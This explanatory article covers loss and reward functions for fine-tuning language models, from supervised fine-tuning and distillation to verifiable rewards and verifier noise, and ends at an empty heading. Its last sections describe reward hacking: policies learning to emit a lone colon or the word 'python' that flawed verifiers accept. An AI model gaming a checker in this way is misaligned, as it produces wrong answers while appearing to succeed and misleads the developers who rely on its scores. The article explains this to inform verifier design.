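# Loss functions and reward functions for fine-tuning language models on preferences and reference answers

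## What a fine-tuning objective does

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Before fine-tuning, the model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, gives the president's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops. To produce this change in behaviour, developers score answers and adjust the model's parameters so that answers with better scores become more probable. The formula that connects the scores to the parameters is called the objective function or, with its sign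 reversed, the loss function.

Learning a score from comparisons is older than chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between segments of an agent's play in Atari games, fitted a reward to the choices and trained the agent on it. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) extended it to instructions in general, using roughly 10,000 example answers, 100,000 comparisons and another 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In May 2023, direct preference optimization (DPO) removed the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert and colleagues coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the Tülu 3 paper in autumn 2024, for training on answers that a program can check, and DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model in 2025. R1's reinforcement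 learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Developers' spending on this stage has grown substantially since.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, a rule that Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, call the autoregressive factorization. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

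$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.625 and 0.8 has probability 0.3 and log-probability −0.51 − 0.47 − 0.22 = −1.20 (natural logarithms throughout). Using logarithms also avoids very small numbers, which computers handle badly. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability near 10⁻²³ but a log-probability of −52.7. The language model in training is called the *policy*, written π, after the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions.

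Real policies have far too many answers to list, so it helps to shrink the problem. Suppose that a user asks a factual question and the policy has three possible answers. Answer A is fluent but wrong, B is correct, and C is a refusal. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Behind each probability stands a *logit*, an unrestricted number *z* which training can raise or lower, and the *softmax* function converts the three logits into probabilities:

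$$\pi(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}}$$

Logits of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 produce the probabilities above, since their exponentials are about 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 5. (Adding the same constant to all three logits would change nothing.) The three answers share a fixed total, so nobody can raise one logit without moving all three probabilities:

| | A (fluent, wrong) | B (correct) | C (refusal) |
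|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| B's logit raised by 0.1 | 0.485 | 0.321 | 0.194 |
| B's logit raised by 1 | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 |

A and C lose probability in proportion to what they had, so A remains two and a half times as probable as C. The derivatives in *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) give the exact rates. Raising a logit raises its probability π at the rate π(1 − π), here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and lowers every other probability at a rate equal to the product of the two probabilities, here 0.15 for A and 0.06 for C.

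A *gradient* is a list of such rates, one for each adjustable parameter, and it points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. For the log-probability of B, the entries are −0.5 for A's logit, +0.7 for B's and −0.2 for C's. Training takes many small steps along such gradients. Adding these entries to the three logits, which is a larger step than a typical training step, raises B's probability from 0.300 to 0.564.

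The example simplifies by giving each answer its own logit. A real model computes logits for tokens, and these all depend on the same billions of parameters, so a training step that makes B more likely also changes the probabilities of answers that resemble B.

### Three kinds of feedback

Developers have three main kinds of evidence about what the step should favour. One is a reference answer, here the text of B, which they train the policy to reproduce. A person or a stronger model must have written B beforehand, and it carries no information about A or C except that they differ from B.

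Developers can instead let the policy answer and have a verifier, which is a program or model, judge the result correct or incorrect. The verifier passes B and fails both A and C, so it treats a refusal and a confident falsehood alike unless its designer handles refusals separately. The verdicts also depend on which answers the policy produces. Four samples contain no B about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the verifier then returns only failures. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, consider the verdict a stronger signal than human judgement where correctness is objective. They name mathematics and code, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run a test suite. Training a policy to imitate a known answer is thus quite different from using that answer to check what the policy produces.

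The remaining kind of feedback is a preference between two answers. It needs no absolute standard, so it can be used for tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no program can check. An annotator who chooses C over A records that an honest refusal is better than a false answer, a distinction missing from the verifier's scores. But an annotator who doesn't know the facts may well choose A over B because A reads better, which makes the label wrong. A preference also doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other, or whether either is good.

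### Reward, objective and loss

A *reward* is a number attached to an answer, with higher meaning better. For the verifier above, the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. An *objective* is the quantity that training tries to raise, and the usual one is the average reward over the answers that the policy gives:

$$J=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=0.5\times 0+0.3\times 1+0.2\times 0=0.3$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this average is the pass rate, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. An answer's reward stays the same when the policy changes, but the objective depends on how likely the policy is to give each answer. If the designer gives refusals a reward of 0.5, the objective for the same policy becomes 0.4, even though its behaviour has not changed.

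A *loss* is the quantity that the optimiser lowers. Optimisation software conventionally minimises, so programmers negate the objective, as Lambert notes, and the loss here is −0.3. A loss need not contain a reward. When developers train on a reference answer, they minimise −log π(B), which is 1.20 at the start and falls towards zero as π(B) approaches 1. Losses from different methods are on different scales, so comparing −0.3 with 1.20 does not show which policy answers better.

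Many objectives also contain a term that discourages the policy from straying too far from where it began. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, one draws answers from a distribution P, records for each the logarithm of how much more probable it is under P than under another distribution Q, and averages:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

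The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. After the change in the last row of the table above, the divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.12. The value depends on the order of the two distributions. If training pushes the policy to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.09 with the new policy as P and 2.20 with the old policy as P. The second value is larger because its average is weighted by the old policy's probabilities, and the old policy often gave answers A and C, which the new one almost never gives.

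Both orders occur in practice. Baptista and colleagues put the data distribution first when they define pretraining, since one can then estimate the loss from samples of text alone. For training on human preferences they put the policy first, and write the loss as

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where 𝔼 denotes an average over the policy's own answers, π_ref is the *starting model*, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers usually call π_ref the reference model, which has nothing to do with a reference answer.)

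### From a number to a gradient

An optimiser needs the gradient of a loss to lower it, and a score alone doesn't provide one. When a person marks B as correct, the score is 1. No formula relates that 1 to the model's parameters, and the person can't say how the mark would change if some token became slightly more probable. Scores from unit tests don't provide a gradient either.

A reward model, i.e. a neural network trained to output a reward, is differentiable, but the text it scores is sampled from the policy. Sampling selects one token and discards the alternatives, so a tiny change in a logit usually leaves the text and its score unchanged, while a slightly larger change may swap in another token and make the score jump. *NeuroMAS* (2026), a paper on systems of several language models, makes this point about generated text, and *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient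 Methods* (2025) makes it about sampling from any list of discrete options.

Some methods get around the sampling step. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, replaces the discrete choice of each token with the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to sampling, and takes its reward from a neural network that has the speech tokens as input. Gradients can then pass from the reward into the model. The method works only when the scorer is differentiable, so people and test suites can't provide the reward.

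The average reward, by contrast, has a gradient no matter who or what scores the answers, because the probabilities in it change smoothly with the logits. With three possible answers, one can write out the whole sum and differentiate it, but a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, too many to score. Policy-gradient methods therefore estimate the gradient from a handful of samples. They treat each score as a constant and differentiate only the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this removes the need for a differentiable model of human preference.

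The resulting update has a simple shape, which most fine-tuning methods share:

$$\text{update}\;\propto\;\sum_{i} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. Each answer *yᵢ* contributes the direction that would make it more probable, multiplied by a weight *wᵢ*. A positive weight pushes the answer up and a negative one pushes it down. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) contains an early version of this formula, and Wang and colleagues and *GVPO* (2025) work out the weights for a range of methods, among them these:

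| Method | Which answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference answers | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | Sampled from a model | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| REINFORCE | Sampled from the policy | The reward |
| GRPO | A group sampled for one prompt | The reward in standard deviations above or below the group's average |
| DPO | A preference pair | Positive for the preferred answer, equally negative for the other |

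Positive and negative weights do not have symmetric effects. If A has a weight of −1 and we take one large step as before, A's probability falls from 0.500 to 0.318 and B's rises to 0.425, but the probability of the refusal, C, also rises, from 0.200 to 0.256. The update is only designed to lower A's probability, and the softmax determines how the lost probability is divided between B and C.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) takes the common shape of these gradients as a sign that post-training methods pursue a single objective that combines expected success rate with closeness to demonstrations. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, place DPO outside their framework because it replaces expected reward with an objective of its own. Their stricter reading seems right. As *GVPO* acknowledges, the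 common shape follows from the chain rule. Any loss that depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of answers will have a gradient of this form, whatever it rewards.

In the worked example, supervised fine-tuning on B, rejection sampling from the current policy, and rejection sampling from a frozen earlier model all give B a weight of 1. They differ only in where the answers come from. The supervised objective is log π(B), so every update is the full gradient of log π(B). A policy that learns from its own samples produces B only three times in ten, so its average update is 0.3 times that gradient, which is exactly the gradient of the pass rate. Sampling from the frozen model differs from both, because the factor stays at 0.3 even after the policy has improved.

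*DeepSeekMath* reports this difference in experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On two benchmarks, rejection sampling from the current policy performed about as well as sampling from the frozen one early in training, and clearly better later. GRPO, which also samples from the current policy but weights each sample according to its reward and allows negative weights, did better still. DeepSeek later used large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for R1, a far larger model.

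## Training on a reference answer token by token

The loss in supervised fine-tuning, called the *cross-entropy*, adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in a reference answer *y\**:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

The formula is the same as in pretraining, but the sum includes only the answer's tokens. As Lambert explains, developers mask the prompt tokens so that the policy learns to write responses and not user queries. In a conversation with several turns, they mask the user's messages and count either all of the model's replies or only the last one. Each probability in the sum is still conditional on the prompt and on the earlier tokens of the reference answer, even where the policy would have written something else, so the policy does not need to generate any text during training.

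Suppose that B is the reference and consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.625 and 0.8. The loss is then −ln 0.3 = 1.204, and its gradient is the earlier one for log π(B) with the signs reversed:

$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_A},\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_B},\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_C}\right)=(0.5,\,-0.7,\,0.2)$$

Each entry in the gradient is the policy's probability minus the target, which is 1 for B and 0 for the others. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so B's logit rises and the other two fall. A's logit falls furthest because the policy gives A the highest probability, not because A is false. Training a real model uses the same subtraction for every token in the vocabulary at each token position.

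### What the loss fits and what it misses

Datasets usually contain many writers' answers, and they may disagree. If *p* is the distribution of their answers, the average loss splits into two parts, as Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, point out:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)+H(p)$$

The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how much the writers' answers vary, and training cannot change it. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the *forward* KL divergence, which takes the data distribution as its first argument. If 80% of writers give B and 20% refuse (C), the loss starts at 1.285, of which 0.785 is divergence and 0.500 is entropy. It reaches its minimum when the policy answers B 80% of the time and C 20%. If a tenth of the writers had given the false answer A, the best policy under this loss would also give A a tenth of the time. Baptista and colleagues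 show that the divergence over whole texts is a sum of divergences over next-token predictions, so fitting one token at a time also fits the distribution of complete answers.

The loss gives no credit to good answers that differ from the reference. If C were the correct answer in different words instead of a refusal, the gradient would still be (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and training would push C down just as it would an equally likely wrong answer. The shared parameters of a real model may weaken this effect, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they will. More references for the same prompt help because each puts some of the target probability on another wording.

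### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the supervised gradient as an average over the policy's own answers, which makes it comparable with reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise. The policy samples B with probability 0.3, and each match has a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.33, so B's gradient has an average weight of 1. If B had a probability of 0.001, each match would have a weight of 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight causes excessively large gradients, unstable training and poor generalisation.

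The claim about size is doubtful. Supervised fine-tuning never samples the answer, so the large weight and the small probability always cancel, and no entry in the gradient on the logits can exceed 1 in absolute value. But the rewriting does identify a difference in emphasis, which is that supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on the references to which the policy gives the lowest probability. For a reference with probability 0.001, the supervised gradient on its logit has a size of 0.999, while the gradient of the pass rate has a size of about 0.001.

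Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}=-\sum_{t}\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big]\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means the optimiser treats the bracket as a constant. Weighting by the probability of the whole answer would change the gradient in the example to (0.15, −0.21, 0.06), which is the negative gradient of the pass rate if B is the only correct answer. But long answers have such small probabilities that this version barely trains the model. DFT instead weights B's three tokens by their own probabilities, 0.6, 0.625 and 0.8, which raises the sum of the token probabilities but still rewards only the reference wording.

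Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, and DFT raised it to 31.6%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with supervised fine-tuning and to 11.0% with DFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, supervised fine-tuning did better, raising accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives little weight to facts the model hasn't learned, because the model assigns them a low probability.

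*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader test, supports this explanation. Across eight models and 27 benchmarks, objectives that give less weight to improbable tokens, including one with the same gradient as DFT, did better than cross-entropy where the model was already strong and worse where it was weak. In between, neither kind was consistently better.

DFT can also create a feedback loop, because a token that becomes more probable gets more weight at the next step. *PriFT* (2026) finds that DFT drifts further from the pretrained model than supervised fine-tuning does, with the probabilities of likely tokens moving close to 1, and recommends using a frozen pretrained model to compute the token weights. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports drift and unstable training, and adds a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. The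 *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using DFT with a KL penalty to train a model with 744 billion parameters, far larger than the small models in the original experiments.

### Distillation

A written reference gives one correct token at each position, but another model can supply a probability for every token. *Distillation* trains a student model to match these probabilities from a teacher. If the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the gradient of the forward KL with respect to the student's logits is (0.4, −0.5, 0.1), which is again the student's probability minus the target. C's logit falls less than it did with B as the only reference, because C's target is now 0.1 instead of 0. Training on a good teacher's probabilities can therefore preserve alternative wordings that a single reference would suppress.

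The *reverse* KL puts the student first, and its gradient here is (0.48, −0.49, 0.01). A student that can copy the teacher exactly would learn the same distribution under either loss, but a smaller student often has to compromise, and the two losses favour different compromises. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher considers likely, while the reverse KL penalises it for producing what the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose a teacher uses two phrasings equally often and a student uses the first 98% of the time. The forward KL is 1.27 and the reverse KL is 0.60. If the student dropped the second phrasing, the forward KL would become infinite, while the reverse KL would rise only to 0.69.

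Developers must also decide whose text the two models score. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the answers, so the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes, as it will have to in use. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) stresses that this choice is separate from the direction of the KL, though on-policy text is a natural fit for the reverse KL when the loss is estimated from sampled tokens. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) derives the gradient for that case. Each sampled token gets the weight log(π_T/π_S), where T is the teacher and S the student. In the example the weights are −1.61 for A, +0.98 for B and −0.69 for C. This feedback is much denser than a verifier's single verdict on a whole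 answer.

An exact calculation needs the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. To reduce the computation, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. Using the teacher's probability for only the sampled token takes even less computation, but a student that samples token A and almost never samples token B would then learn that A is poor without learning that B is good. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this as a statistical handicap of on-policy training. Answers written by the teacher show which tokens it prefers, even without its probabilities.

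Distillation is possible even without a stronger model. In self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2026, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that has the reference answer in its prompt. The student answers without seeing the reference, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. They tuned both methods for the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine earlier abilities. In percentage points, they found:

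| New task | Gain, supervised | Gain, self-distillation | Earlier abilities lost, supervised | Earlier abilities lost, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam. Its training took about 1.9 times as much compute because the student had to generate text. With evaluation included, the ratio was 1.3.

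### Forgetting

The right-hand columns of the table measure *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the same prompts for both. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robotics model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and forgetting. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply in mathematics.

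Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much the trained model forgot. A fitted curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

They explain that many policies can solve a task, and that training on the policy's own answers favours one close to the starting model. Suppose again that C is the correct answer in different words, so a verifier accepts both B and C. Discarding A and rescaling the rest gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, with a divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. Training on B until the model always gives that answer results in a divergence of 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the rescaled policy is the closest to the starting model of all policies that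 are always correct. They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest such policy under certain conditions, but these include a convexity assumption that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

Two of their experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. In the image task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, they tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference in forgetting. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved like GRPO, and an off-policy method that used them behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

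Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on that test by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the model's MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering its average on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most settings. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but training on fresh answers, generated by the current policy at the start of each pass through the data, largely prevented it.

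The evidence for the KL explanation was weaker. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reported that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill than a supervised one, even though its divergence was larger.

The strongest challenge to the whole comparison came in November 2026, when Joshi and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' MMLU experiment. With the original supervised settings, they also saw scores on the other tasks fall sharply, by 33.0 points. They then cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth, and the batch size from 128 examples to 16. The gain on MMLU rose from 9.3 to 12.1 points, and scores on the other tasks improved by 0.6. GRPO gained 12.0 points on MMLU and lost 1.2 on the other tasks. So supervised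 fine-tuning doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, and part of the reported gap came from the choice of settings.

Some of the gap remains after retuning. On the same task with a model of 1 billion parameters, the retuned supervised run gained 6.2 points and lost 2.7, while GRPO gained 8.7 and lost 0.1. *RL's Razor* had already compared the best of many settings for each method. A wider range of settings seems to preserve earlier abilities when training is on-policy.

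*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified model why supervised training risks forgetting. If the data contain only the new task, the forward KL is smallest when the old behaviour has vanished, and mixing in old examples removes the problem. Real training stops well before that minimum, but developers may not notice how much the model has forgotten. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry experiment, picking the supervised settings by the chemistry score alone raised that score by another 2.2 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 7.1. Neither the training loss nor the size of the parameter changes revealed this decline. Testing three of the nine earlier abilities was enough to find the better settings.

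## Scoring a whole answer against ground truth

Developers can also use a reference answer to score the policy's own answers. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, it is a *verifiable reward*, and its average is the pass rate *p*. The policy can use any wording that the correctness check accepts.

Suppose the question in the worked example asks for the capital of Australia. A is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", B is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and C is "I don't know".

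### Exact match, unit tests and proofs

Exact match is the strictest check. A program extracts the final answer from the policy's text, removes spaces and other formatting, compares it with the reference, and outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works well for a city's name, a multiple-choice letter or a whole number, but many answers have several correct forms. A plain comparison of characters rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so most mathematical checkers also use symbolic algebra. These checkers can still reject correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) shows one rejecting −4*in* because the reference is −4*ni*, with the *i* in a different typeface. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit that gave four configurations of common checkers the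 same correct rewrites of reference answers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%.

Developers can avoid the problem by asking only questions with easily checked answers, but this changes what the policy is trained to do. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 69.3% to 55.6%, partly because the model had been working backwards from the options. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about the same topics in three formats. Its average benchmark score rose from a baseline of 13.3% to 25.2% with multiple-choice questions, 31.2% with numerical answers, and 31.8% with equations, matrices and other expressions.

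For code, a set of unit tests replaces the reference answer. Each test runs the program on an input and checks the output. The reward is 1 if every test passes or, in some set-ups, the fraction of tests passed. A correct program passes however it is written, but a wrong program also passes if it handles the tested inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes, fell by up to 28.9%.

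A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement and a proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem its author had in mind. An audit of five benchmarks, also in the survey, lists 4,833 findings. They include trivially true statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which lower them.

### Judges, word overlap, likelihood and rubrics

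Developers can give a language model the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent, instead of writing rules for equivalence. Such a judge easily handles reordered symbols and renamed variables. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 model and a rule-based checker, math-verify, disagreed, and had people decide each one. The people sided with o3 in 94% of the cases. The sample leaves out every answer on which the two agreed, so this figure doesn't measure either checker's overall accuracy. A judge can also make mistakes that no rule would make, and some judges accept answers with no content.

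Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words or short phrases that an answer shares with the reference and return a number between 0 and 1. They don't test whether the answer is correct. In the simplest version of ROUGE, which weighs shared words against the lengths of both texts, the false answer A scores 0.83 because five of its six words match. B scores 1, and the refusal C scores 0. The correct answer "It is Canberra" scores only 0.44. With these rewards, the average is 0.717 and its gradient on the three logits is (0.058, 0.085, −0.143), so the update makes the false answer more probable and the refusal less probable. With exact match, the gradient is (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06), which makes the false answer less probable.

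In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues sampled many summaries of a text and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model trained on people's preferences. As they chose from larger samples, the quality of the summaries picked by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than that of the summaries picked by the reward model. Overlap did better in *BLEUBERI* (2025), which used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, with strong models' answers as references. The resulting models were competitive with ones trained on reward models across four instruction-following benchmarks. The two results are compatible. A long, well-written reference shares structure and vocabulary with many good answers, whereas a single word may determine whether a short factual answer is correct.

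Another option is to use the policy's own probability for the reference answer. In VeriFree (2025), the policy writes its reasoning *z*, and the training program then appends the reference answer *y\** and uses π(*y\** | *x*, *z*) as the reward. Suppose that half of the policy's reasoning leads to a 50% chance of answering B, and the other half to a 10% chance. The rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, and their average is 0.3, the pass rate under exact match. The method thus has the same objective as exact match when only one wording is correct, but it avoids the luck of sampling the final answer. The reward itself depends on the parameters, so the gradient has two parts:

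$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The second is the supervised gradient on that answer, weighted by its probability.

Long references have tiny probabilities, and one unexpected word can bring the reward close to zero. RLPR (2025) therefore averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, and subtracts the average the policy reaches without reasoning. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.01 and 0.8, the product is 0.005 and the average is 0.47. The average is more stable, but it is no longer a probability of being right, and the token with probability 0.01 may be the one that matters. Neither method needs a verifier, but both give little credit for correct answers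 that are worded differently from the reference.

Rubrics suit questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. A judge marks each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Suppose a rubric for the worked example gives 5 points for naming Canberra, 3 for stating nothing false and 2 for being brief. A earns 0.2, B earns 1 and C earns 0.5, so the rubric scores an honest refusal above a falsehood, while exact match scores them the same. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, these rewards worked better than asking the judge for a single overall mark. But a rubric can itself be wrong. Its author may leave out a criterion or weight it badly, and the policy will then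 learn the wrong priorities even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

### Random errors

Suppose that a verifier accepts each correct answer with probability *a* and each wrong answer with probability *b*, whatever else the answer contains. The expected reward is

$$a\,p+b\,(1-p)=b+(a-b)\,p$$

The constant *b* has no gradient, so the gradient of the expected reward is (*a* − *b*) times the gradient of the pass rate. For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the factor is 0.8. In the example, the expected reward is 0.34 instead of 0.30, and the gradient shrinks from (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) to (−0.12, 0.168, −0.048). The gradient's direction doesn't change, so the best policy is still the one that always gives B. If *a* equals *b*, the verdicts carry no information, and if *a* is smaller than *b*, training makes the policy worse.

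Experiments broadly support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems. For each prompt, with probability *q*, they reversed the test results of all the sampled answers. The reversal changes the sign of each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better the answer scored than expected for its prompt, so the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*. At *q* = 0.2 this factor is 0.6, yet the final score was within one percentage point of the uncorrupted run's 89.0%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2.9 to +1.8 points. The score was about 2 points lower at *q* = 0.3 and substantially lower from *q* = 0.4.

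The formula leaves out some things that matter in practice. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. Reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 89.1%. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and one false verdict among several correct ones distorts the comparison. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models noise with the two error rates above, and its experiments with code show that wrongly accepting answers does more harm than wrongly rejecting them, even when *a* − *b* is the same. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the factor was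 still 0.4.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Real verifiers rarely make random mistakes. They reject certain formats and accept certain phrases, so each answer *y* has its own probability of acceptance, *v*(*y*), and the expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,v(y)$$

The factor *a* − *b* no longer describes the effect, because the best policy now gives the answer with the highest *v*(*y*), whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose that the verifier accepts B with probability 0.9, never accepts A or C, and always accepts a fourth answer, D, which consists of a single colon. If the policy gives D once in a thousand answers, only about 0.14% of its wrong answers earn a reward, and an auditor would probably rate the verifier as excellent. But D earns 1 and B earns only 0.9 on average, so the policy that maximises this reward always gives D.

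Whether training reaches that outcome depends on how often the policy samples D. In arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw applied only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

Wrong rejections are less dangerous, but they also change what the policy is trained to do. If a verifier always rejects correct answers in an unusual format, the policy learns to give correct answers only in an accepted format. It learns nothing from prompts where it always uses the unusual format.

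### How often verifiers err

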